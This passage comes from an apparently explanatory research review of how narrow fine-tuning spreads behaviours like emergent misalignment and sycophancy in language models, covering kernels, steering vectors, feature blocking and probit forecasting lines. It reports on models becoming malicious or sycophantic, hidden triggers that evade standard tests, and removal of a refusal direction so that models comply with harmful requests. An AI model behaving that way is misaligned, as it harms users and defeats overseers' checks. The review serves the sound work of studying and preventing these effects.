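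Ren and Sutherland put all of this into one formula in 2024, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to models that refuse harmless requests. For a small step, the log-probabilities of the next token on prompt *x*′ change by approximately

Δ log π(*y*|*x*′) ≈ −η · *A*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′,*x*) · *G*(*x*,*y*).

*G* is the error on the training example, and *A* converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. *K*, called the neural tangent kernel, replaces the dot product and compares the gradients of the two prompts' scores with respect to every weight. The formula covers a single token, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it only to the first token of a response. This is reasonable for refusals, which tend to open in a few standard ways, but less so for a long answer that turns harmful halfway through.

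Some evidence suggests that overlap between prompts matters in real models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. They measured how much the training and test prompts' activations overlapped before fine-tuning, and then how similarly fine-tuning shifted the two sets of activations. More overlap was associated with more similar shifts, while random directions showed almost no such relationship. They analyzed one layer at a time and fine-tuned only with LoRA. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts share a functional structure.

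### Where the linear picture fails

A language model is not linear in its weights, so the formula is accurate only for small changes. In training, the errors of thousands of steps can add up. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied how far a fine-tuned model can depart from its linear approximation

*f̄*(*x*) = *f*<sub>θ₀</sub>(*x*) + ∇*f*<sub>θ₀</sub>(*x*) · (θ − θ₀),

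where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. Their upper bound on the gap is larger when training lasts longer, when the model starts with larger errors on the demonstrations, and when its gradients change quickly as the weights move. Penalizing the squared distance from θ₀ tightens the bound, but too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task. They also point to earlier work in which the fine-tuning of language models did not always behave linearly. The proofs assume squared error, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses log-probabilities.

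Another problem is that fine-tuning changes the features themselves. In the linear model, **φ**(*x*) stays fixed while the weights move, but fine-tuning a network alters the activations from which later layers compute. In the plot from abstention training, for example, facts the model knew and fictional facts were clearly separate before fine-tuning and overlapped afterward. A dot product measured at the start would not describe the model at the end. However, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stayed roughly stable during the fine-tuning of language models. If this holds, a forecaster could more reliably rank prompts by how much the model's responses to them will change than predict the size of each change.

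In the experiment with US presidents, the random seed determined whether the model generalized. No correction to the dot product would predict this, because a linear model trained to convergence from the same starting weights reaches the same solution whatever the order of the examples. The differences between seeds must come from the nonlinear part of training or from LoRA's random initial weights.

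### Fine-tuning as a constant push

If the representations of all prompts share a large component, a small weight change affects them all in nearly the same way, and fine-tuning resembles steering with one fixed vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning sometimes does almost exactly this. They trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks in which the model has to apply something its training data only implies. In one task, the model learned to choose the risky option in many invented scenarios, none of which labeled an option as risky. They then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker.

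Researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA correction in a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 correction can add any mixture of 64 directions, whereas a rank-1 correction can add only one, because *BA***h** is always a multiple of the single column of *B*. Nearly all of the recorded vectors still lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1. For a model trained to choose safe options, the tokens most closely associated with this direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

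Training only a vector to add to the activations, without LoRA, worked as well as LoRA or better on the tasks without a hidden trigger. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only added vectors by reinforcement learning nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics for most combinations of model and dataset. A fixed vector can't contain a procedure for solving equations, so the procedure was presumably in the model already. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases, which suggests that some of the improvement required changes that depend on the input.

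Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the relevant concept and uses it in many later computations, and that fine-tuning finds a direction toward it. They call the hypothesis "fuzzy", and some of their results do not fit it well. In one task, they gave a real city, such as London, a code name such as "City 12345" and trained the model on its distances from other cities. The obvious direction would be the difference between the activations for "London" and those for the code name. Adding that difference worked in early layers, but training found a vector almost perpendicular to it, and yet another vector when repeated with a different random seed. Several directions can apparently have the same effect, so a forecaster who knows a concept's direction in the untuned model still cannot tell which direction training will find.

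A constant vector can produce different behavior in different contexts. When the researchers trained the model to take risks only if a trigger was present, adding a single vector to the last token of every prompt was enough to produce this behavior. They found evidence that the vector changed what the model's attention heads attended to, so that it had an effect only when the trigger was present. A constant vector could likewise produce a persona that appears in chat and weakens in agentic tasks.

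### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds a nearly constant direction to a model's activations, that direction should be visible even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of this difference to its activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk to earn higher returns.

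The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received these steered texts and the tokens associated with the difference, and could also send the models five prompts. It correctly identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the texts and tokens did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

To learn why training produces such a direction, the researchers took models trained on documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes, and replaced only their activations along that direction with the original model's. The loss on the training documents rose, so the direction had been helping the model predict them. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so there the direction had been worsening predictions. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing activations along almost any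 direction disrupted that model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues interpret the direction as a form of overfitting, since a constant bias toward one subject improves predictions when every training document is about that subject.

If a small update spreads because the same push on every prompt lowers the training loss, adding ordinary text to the training data should remove that advantage. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary text. The smallest amount weakened the traces considerably, and with the largest, steering brought out little more than it would in a model without this training. The linear model gives the same result, because the push now raises the loss on ordinary prompts. But the Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the effect there.

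This counts against using narrow datasets to explain fine-tuning in general. The researchers found little or no trace after broad chat training. It counts less against the explanation for narrow datasets themselves, because a push that comes from overfitting still affects other topics. It is unclear whether the direction that makes a model talk about stocks is also the one that makes it malicious. The mixing experiments tested false facts, not personas.

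The same behavior can also leave very different traces in a model's activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four techniques for reading activations gave widely different results depending on the training method, the quirk and the model. The quirk was often harder to read when the researchers built it into the model's original preference training instead of adding it later, and usually harder still when the model learned it from another model's responses.

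### The cost of a narrow solution

Many different weight changes would fit the medical example equally well, and some of them would leave cooking alone. Suppose training must raise the medical score by 1. The gradient steps all point along (2, 1, 0), so they add up to the weight change (0.4, 0.2, 0), which has length 0.45 and raises the cooking score by 0.8. The shortest change that raises the medical score by 1 and leaves the cooking score unchanged is (2/9, 5/9, −4/9). Its length is 0.75, which is 67% longer, because it needs a negative cooking weight to cancel the effect of the advice weight.

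In general, the narrow solution is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as long as the broad one, where *c* is the cosine similarity between the two prompts. Here *c* is 0.8, so the narrow solution is about 67% longer. With the weak advice feature, *c* is 0.2 and it is only 2% longer. Avoiding spread therefore takes a larger update when the topics are more alike.

In a linear model, gradient descent from the original weights ends at the smallest weight change that fits the demonstrations. This is the broad solution, because fitting the demonstrations does not require the negative weight that would limit the spread. Keeping the weight change small therefore would not prevent the spread if the model still has to fit the demonstrations.

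Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a version of this for nonlinear models. They call the change on other prompts spillover, and measure it by the average squared change in the model's output. If training fits the demonstrations and the weights stay close to where they started, then

spillover ≥ constant × (γ ‖*r*₀‖ / σ)².

Here ‖*r*₀‖ is the size of the model's initial errors on the demonstrations, and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter its outputs on them. γ measures the overlap. It is the smallest effect that a weight change of length 1 can have on the other prompts when that change is a combination of the demonstrations' gradients. For the medical and cooking questions, γ is 4/√5 and σ is √5, so an initial error of 1 gives 0.8 inside the parentheses, the same 80% as before.

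γ and σ depend only on the original model and the prompts, and the initial errors require only the demonstrated answers as well. A forecaster could therefore calculate the bound before fine-tuning. It would be of little use for a typical dataset, though. With thousands of demonstrations, there will almost certainly be some combination of gradients that barely affects the other prompts, which brings γ close to zero. The theorem is more informative about a handful of examples. It also treats all changes in output alike, so it can't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has started using more bullet points.

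Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on a small network with one attention layer, using artificial data. Spillover rose when they made the fine-tuning and test inputs share more directions. Penalizing weight changes reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover was still large when the overlap was large. In another test, spillover grew as the test inputs moved farther away, which the researchers take as evidence that distance does not explain it. This result is less surprising than it sounds because they increased the distance by making the inputs larger, and in a linear model doubling an input doubles the dot product. They leave confirming the mechanism in real language models to future work.

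The evidence from language models is indirect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues found that the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the less harmless its answers to general questions tended to be. They then tried 29 learning-rate schedules, on one model and one dataset, to look for a narrow solution. None fitted the training data equally well while keeping the model better aligned on other topics. They acknowledge that the schedules may all have reached much the same solution, so a narrow one might exist that changing the learning rate alone does not reach.

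### Directions that predate fine-tuning

A shared direction makes the broad solution easy to learn only if the model already has that direction. The early persona vectors in OLMo-3 meet this condition for several traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested the vectors after each of three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training weakened the evil and sycophantic traits more than the other stages did, but the directions still worked, so post-training seems to have made these personas rarer without removing them. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed a similar pattern.

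The earliest and final vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, well above the 0.016 or so typical of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The direction probably forms before the researchers could first extract it, since their method requires a model that writes coherent text. But, as with the features for unfamiliar names, successful steering does not show that fine-tuning on bad medical advice uses the direction.

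Directions can also be linked by how the model stores them. A model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, so it can't make all their directions perpendicular. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes the result as interference, in which changing one feature inevitably disturbs others. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units along the first also moves them 3 units along the second.

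*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment, relating the spread of harmful behavior to how close features lie to one another. On this account, training that strengthens a feature for bad advice would also strengthen nearby harmful features, even if the model did not need them to fit the data. The small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) placed features that tend to occur together at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side. Features for two kinds of bad behavior that often appear in the same pretraining texts might therefore end up close together.

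If the medical and cooking questions share an advice feature, a person could guess that by reading them. Closeness between features is harder to forecast from the questions alone, because two models trained on different text might arrange the same features differently.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Not every direction carries over from the base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two assistants built from it, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with full post-training. They found a truthfulness direction in each of the three models by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones.

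The directions were very similar. A classifier built from the base model's direction could tell true from false statements using the finished assistant's activations. On each of six test sets, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of a classifier built from the assistant itself. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the assistant's "true" and "false" answers about as effectively as using the assistant's own direction. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

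The researchers then repeated the procedure with harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction. The table shows how many of 100 requests of each kind the finished assistant refused when the researchers changed its activations along different versions of this direction.

| | Unchanged | Its own direction | Direction from supervised fine-tuning | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
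| Harmful requests, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but their other results make this less clear. The same base direction made the assistant with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its direction lowered this only to 17%, so that direction may have mostly represented harmful content and had little connection to refusing. The assistant's refusal direction can also make the base model refuse, which means the base model's later layers can already turn some direction into a refusal. Post-training may have added the link from harmful requests to that direction.

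Pretraining includes many dialogues, but it may not give a base model a ready link between a harmful request and a refusal. This could help explain why the 13 refusals in LIMA's training data seem to have done so little, while 30 dialogues greatly improved conversation. The explanation is tentative because the studies used different models. A missing refusal direction also matters less for emergent misalignment, because most of those experiments fine-tune an assistant that already has one. A forecaster should examine the exact model that a developer intends to fine-tune, since its base model may lack a direction that matters.

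### Blocking features during training

Researchers can test whether existing features cause the spread by preventing them from growing during training. If the features are only a by-product, the model should become misaligned anyway. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder on the activations of layer 20 of 32.

To choose the features, they adapted OpenAI's procedure for finding persona features, comparing the original model with a copy that incorrect financial advice had made misaligned. They kept 20 features that could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned copy behave better under steering. Next they started again from the original model and added a penalty to the loss:

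*L* = *L*<sub>SFT</sub> + λ · average of Σ<sub>k</sub> max(0, *z*<sub>k</sub> − *z*<sub>k</sub><sup>base</sup>)²

*L*<sub>SFT</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, *z*<sub>k</sub> is the activity of feature *k* in the model during training, *z*<sub>k</sub><sup>base</sup> is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless a feature becomes more active than in the frozen copy. For features that became less active in the misaligned model, the signs are reversed.

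After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of general prompts. With the penalty weight λ at 1,000, that rate fell to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as without the penalty. With λ at 100,000, the misalignment rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. With the layers above layer 20 frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

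Ustaomeroglu and Qu also penalized the same 20 features while training on other datasets, including bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars. Averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's performance on the training task fell by about 4% of its original level. Penalizing 20 random features did not have this effect, and choosing features only by how much their activity had changed worked less well. Training on bad advice therefore spread misalignment partly through the features identified by steering, and did so in much the same way across topics. Finding these features the first time required a complete fine-tuning run, because they came from the study's own misaligned model.

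The experiment answers the question that the 29 learning schedules left open. A narrow solution exists, in which a model gives bad financial advice but remains mostly harmless elsewhere, but ordinary training does not find it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares two ways of restraining a Qwen model trained on malicious responses. Without restraint, the model gave misaligned answers 29.6% of the time. Corridor regularization, which limits drift along a trait direction, lowered the average rate to 6.5% without reducing accuracy on the training task, though runs varied widely (standard deviation 5.3 points). A less targeted method, which penalizes any departure from the model's original next-token probabilities, lowered the rate to 9.9% but reduced accuracy by 8.8 points.

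When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the block, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the layers above layer 20, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the block. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the retrained model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's during generation. The signal was therefore still passing through that layer, but outside the 20 blocked features.

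Repeating the search on this model revealed new features in the same layer that could steer it toward misalignment. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. This would be expected if a broad change is the easiest way to lower the loss and the model has many overlapping directions that can produce it. Blocking the easiest directions makes the spread slower and harder, but the training data still contains no example that counts against the broad change.

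## How far a behavior spreads once it is learned

If ordinary training tends to find the broad solution, how far a behavior spreads may depend mainly on how thoroughly the model learns it. In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that it often does. When they plotted the rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers out of domain against the in-domain rate, different models and training settings fell along nearly the same curve.

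### The probit line

The curve becomes a straight line after a probit transform of both rates:

probit(out) = *a* + *b* · probit(in)

The probit of a rate *p* is the number *z* such that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *z* with probability *p*. The probit of 50% is 0, the probit of 84% is about 1, and the probit of 16% is about −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 89% to 99% is about four times as large in probits as a rise from 50% to 60%.

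For example, on a line with *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.8, an in-domain rate of 50% has a probit of 0, so the out-of-domain probit is −0.5, or a rate of about 31%. An in-domain rate of 90% has a probit of 1.28, so the out-of-domain probit is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.52, or a rate of about 70%. The ratio of the out-of-domain rate to the in-domain rate rises from 0.62 to 0.78 although both points lie on the same line, which is another reason the ratio is a crude measure of breadth.

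The linear model with shared features predicts nearly the same relationship. If the scores are log-odds and 80% of any change in the medical score carries over to cooking, the two scores lie on a line with slope 0.8 however long training lasts. The line is nearly the same in probits, because log-odds are close to a constant multiple of probits except at extreme rates. Mukherjee and colleagues don't derive their line from a mechanism, but if this model is right, *b* measures how much of the change carries over.

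The experiments used five assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which has no attention heads. Training for the unsafe persona used advice about medicine or extreme sports, and testing covered the other of those two topics as well as cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social situations. Training for sycophancy used legal or medical questions, and testing also covered finance, security and sports. The experiments varied the learning rate for every model. For the larger Qwen model, they also varied the number of examples, the number of passes through them, the batch size, the LoRA rank and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

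For each of 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the runs of all five models and fitted one line. R² was at least 0.9 for every pair, and 0.97 for training on medicine and testing on home repairs. These values slightly overstate how well the line fits, because even a rough relationship gives a high R² over a wide enough range, and the learning rates ranged from too low to have any effect to high enough to make nearly every answer unsafe.

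A harder test is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median R² in this test was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy. R² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe behavior, which means the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's average every time. The lowest R², −6.81, was for OLMo trained on sports and tested on cooking. Its out-of-domain rates hardly varied, which makes R² very sensitive to small errors, and the typical error in that case was 14 percentage points. Across all tests, the median error was about 10 points for both personas.

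OLMo was also the clearest exception when the researchers fitted each model separately. With training on sports and testing on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. The full-parameter runs all used one random seed, so the study can't show how far a repeated run would fall from the line.

The rates depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, a Qwen model, had detailed instructions for each topic. When GPT-4o scored the same responses with the original instructions from the insecure-code study, the highest in-domain rate fell from 98% to 25%. Across about 547,000 responses, 25.4% were judged unsafe under the topic-specific instructions and 4.3% under the original ones. The relationship was still close to a straight line under both. A developer could therefore use either judge, but would need to use the same one to fit the line and to apply it.

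### What the line can forecast

The line by itself can't predict a new model's out-of-domain rate from its training dataset. A developer needs earlier fine-tuning runs tested on both topics to fit the line, and then needs the new model's in-domain rate, which can't be measured until that model has been trained. By then the developer could also test the model out of domain directly.

The method does allow a conditional forecast. A developer who plans to train until 90% of medical answers show the behavior could use the illustrative line to predict that about 70% of home-repair answers will show it too. A full forecast would also require another way to predict the in-domain rate, which is probably the easier of the two predictions because the demonstrations show the in-domain behavior directly. The method can't make predictions for a topic that nobody tested in the earlier runs, because each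 pair of topics has its own line.

### Training settings that move a model along the line

Mukherjee and colleagues found that most training settings change how far a model moves along the line but barely change the line itself. For the larger Qwen model, the slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 256. Changing the weight decay also moved the slope by at most 0.13.

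One would expect this if the slope depends on the overlap between topics. A higher learning rate or a longer run produces a larger weight change, which moves the in-domain and out-of-domain scores together. A low LoRA rank limits the number of directions an update can use, but a broad change may need only one, as the rank-1 experiments on emergent misalignment showed. The test of weight decay was weak because even the strongest setting would shrink each weight by only about 0.01% in a run of 128 steps at a learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>.

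The 29 learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried fit this pattern too. Some seemed to offer a better trade-off between training loss and alignment than others, but the largest advantage shrank as the researchers collected more test responses, as it would if it were mostly noise.

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, but its misalignment fell by 76.5%. This result could still fit the line, because a small drop near 100% is a large change in probits. For example, with *a* = −2 and *b* = 0.8, lowering the in-domain rate from 99.9% to 97% would lower the out-of-domain rate from 68% to 31%. The comparison is only loose, because their task score is not an elicitation rate. Still, a developer who can accept slightly incomplete learning may avoid much of the spread without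 changing the line.

### Training only the later layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope depended on which layers they trained. They trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe behavior learned from medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

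Training only the early layers sometimes spread the behavior more than training the whole model. For OLMo trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 when the whole model was trained, and 0.69 when only the last three layers were trained. For the smaller Qwen model tested on cybersecurity, the slope was about 0.77 both when only the first three layers were trained and when the whole model was.

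A flatter line does not always mean less spread, as two illustrative lines with *a* = −0.5 show.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate if *b* = 0.8 | Out-of-domain rate if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 70% | 51% |
| 99% | 91% | 67% |

The flatter line means less spread only above the point where the two lines cross, so the researchers also compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. When both runs had an in-domain rate of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and the out-of-domain rate was lower in 94% of those comparisons. About three-quarters of all comparisons came from the larger Qwen model, so the size of the effect is less certain for the other models.

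The neural tangent kernel may explain why the choice of layers to train affects how far a behavior spreads while the learning rate does not. The kernel is a sum over every weight that training can change. Raising the learning rate multiplies the whole sum, but freezing a layer removes that layer's part of it. If medical and home-repair questions overlap more in the early layers than in the late ones, training only the late layers would carry less of the change from one topic to the other.

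Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but there is evidence against a simpler one, that broad behavior depends on features found only at certain depths. If it did, steering at those depths should also spread the behavior most. Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers, but its slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did find evidence that points to the earlier layers. When misalignment returned despite blocked features, they replaced the model's activations on the prompt with the original model's, one layer at a time. Replacing them in earlier layers reduced misalignment substantially more than replacing them in later ones.

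Mukherjee and colleagues also found the depth effect in an ordinary skill, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They trained the larger Qwen model on this task and scored it against reference answers, without a judge model. Performance on other kinds of text and in other languages again followed steeper lines when they trained earlier layers.

For sycophancy, however, the out-of-domain rate nearly equaled the in-domain rate, whether the researchers trained the first or last layers. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that other topics are effectively in-domain. The prompts may be part of the reason. In the published examples from both the legal and the medical data, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the test prompts have the same form, little changes except the topic.

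### Topic and task

A prompt's topic is what it is about, and its task is what it asks the model to do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated topic from task by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained models on harmful responses from one of the 12 combinations at a time and tested them on all 12.

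Misalignment generally spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because responses to both can include direct instructions to the user. The unsafe-behavior lines of Mukherjee and colleagues come from training and testing on requests for advice, so they probably overstate the spread to a task such as summarizing.

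Askin and colleagues checked the result with a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them vary topic similarity and task similarity separately. Both kinds of similarity increased the spread, but task similarity had a larger effect. Across six artificial tasks, misalignment also spread further to other topics when the model had learned the original task well. One explanation they offer is that the model uses the same computations on every topic when it has learned a task well, and otherwise relies on patterns specific to each topic.

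Even prompts for the same task and topic differ in how much room they leave for a bad answer. A question about a risky investment allows plausible but harmful advice much more easily than a request to summarize a passage about math. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, without seeing any answers, and prompts with higher ratings tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. A low rate of misaligned answers on a topic may therefore mean only that the test prompts left little room for them.

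Semantic distance does matter for opinions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from direct politics, but the training still affected a separate task that measures gender bias. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or on separate tasks. The two experiments differ in subject as well as format (conversations or documents), so format alone may not explain the difference in spread.

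### Model size

Larger models may be more prone to broad misalignment. Across GPT-4o and 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the misalignment caused by insecure code. For reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

The first correlation comes mostly from a few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Smaller models show no clear trend. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were somewhat less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant. They also cite another study in which, after training on medical data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was misaligned far more often than an 8-billion-parameter one.

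These studies measure how misaligned the models became, not breadth. A larger model could show more misalignment because it learned the demonstrated behavior more thoroughly, which would place it further along the same line. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lay close to shared lines, but that range is too narrow to show whether a model with several hundred billion parameters would too.

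Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned before training on insecure code deteriorated more. The correlation was −0.60 and held after they accounted for model size. They warn that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

### Fixed prompts and formats

If every demonstration contains the same system prompt or formatting, the model can learn to show the behavior mainly when that pattern is present. In the linear model, the medical example has feature values (2, 1, 0) for advice, medicine and cooking. A fixed system prompt can be added as a fourth feature with value 2. The example's dot product with itself is then 9, and its dot product with the cooking question is 8 if that question has the same system prompt and 4 if it doesn't. Training on the medical example therefore moves the cooking score 89% as far as the medical score when the system prompt is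 present, but only 44% as far without it.

A researcher who trains a model with one system prompt and tests it with another can misjudge how far a behavior has spread. In one set of experiments on insecure code, switching from the model's default system prompt to another neutral one considerably lowered the measured misalignment. Patterns unrelated to the behavior can have the same effect, but they don't always. When researchers trained a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters, an irrelevant system prompt made these habits spread more.

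Some methods for preventing misalignment may work partly in this way. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior, then remove it when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model to learn them as a general habit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models from several training setups showed 0% misalignment on standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the training data. The interventions often lowered the rate of misalignment even with the cues present. But a developer who forecasts only the average rate on ordinary prompts could correctly predict zero and still release a model with a hidden trigger, like the distinctive formatting that brought out the Hitler persona.

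### The pretraining checkpoint

The same data can push misalignment in opposite directions, depending on when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus followed a superficial pattern or worked out the answer. In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to solve the next problem instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call these sudden switches mode-hopping.

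Researchers took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, fine-tuned each on insecure code, and measured the probability each assigned to misaligned answers on general multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning raised that probability at some checkpoints and slightly lowered it at others, and the direction changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

The switches in the prompting tests are unlikely to be noise. Performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable across the same checkpoints, and one further training step barely changed the answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but didn't remove it. Wen and colleagues made these checks only on the prompting tests, so the evidence for the fine-tuning result is weaker. The probability of choosing a misaligned option is also an indirect measure of what a model would write.

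Persona directions appear early in OLMo's pretraining and keep working, yet their effects come and go. Another test by Wen and colleagues suggests why. They put 90 facts about Hitler's life in the prompt. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the larger OLMo identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. The model apparently kept its representation of the person while its use of that representation fluctuated. The link from insecure code to a malicious persona might fluctuate in the same way. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial computations compete for limited capacity, and that recent pretraining data determines which prevail.

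Developers usually fine-tune a finished model, but that model also starts from one particular checkpoint. A forecast based only on the text of the insecure-code data would be the same for every checkpoint, so it would be wrong for some. Finding the relevant feature in the model may not be enough to make an accurate forecast either.

Other results suggest that the effect of some training data depends less on pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how AI was discussed in the pretraining data of four models. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, all four became misaligned, including the two with the lowest rates of misalignment beforehand. These datasets produce misalignment more reliably than insecure code does, so their effect may depend less on a fragile link.

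Askin and colleagues found a similar contrast in artificial tasks. They raised the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% and then fine-tuned the model on one topic. The spread to other topics stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. For the hardest task, the spread also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the fine-tuned topic, so better learning of the behavior does not fully explain the increase.

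### Whether one test can stand in for another

A developer can't test every topic, so it would help if a model that kept a behavior narrow on one out-of-domain test also did so on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether results on one such test carry over to others in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others at several points during training.

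Scores on two out-of-domain tests will usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each out-of-domain score from the in-domain score and kept only the error:

*e*<sub>t</sub> = out<sub>t</sub> − *f*(in<sub>t</sub>)

Here *t* is the point in training and *f* is a curve fitted separately for each test. They then correlated the errors on one test with those on another. A strong positive correlation would mean that models that do better than expected on one test also tend to do so on the other.

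Correlations between test scores showed no consistent pattern. Scores on the same two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. Neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the correlations more consistent. One OPT model scored 86.0% on one out-of-domain test and 49.7%, about chance, on another.

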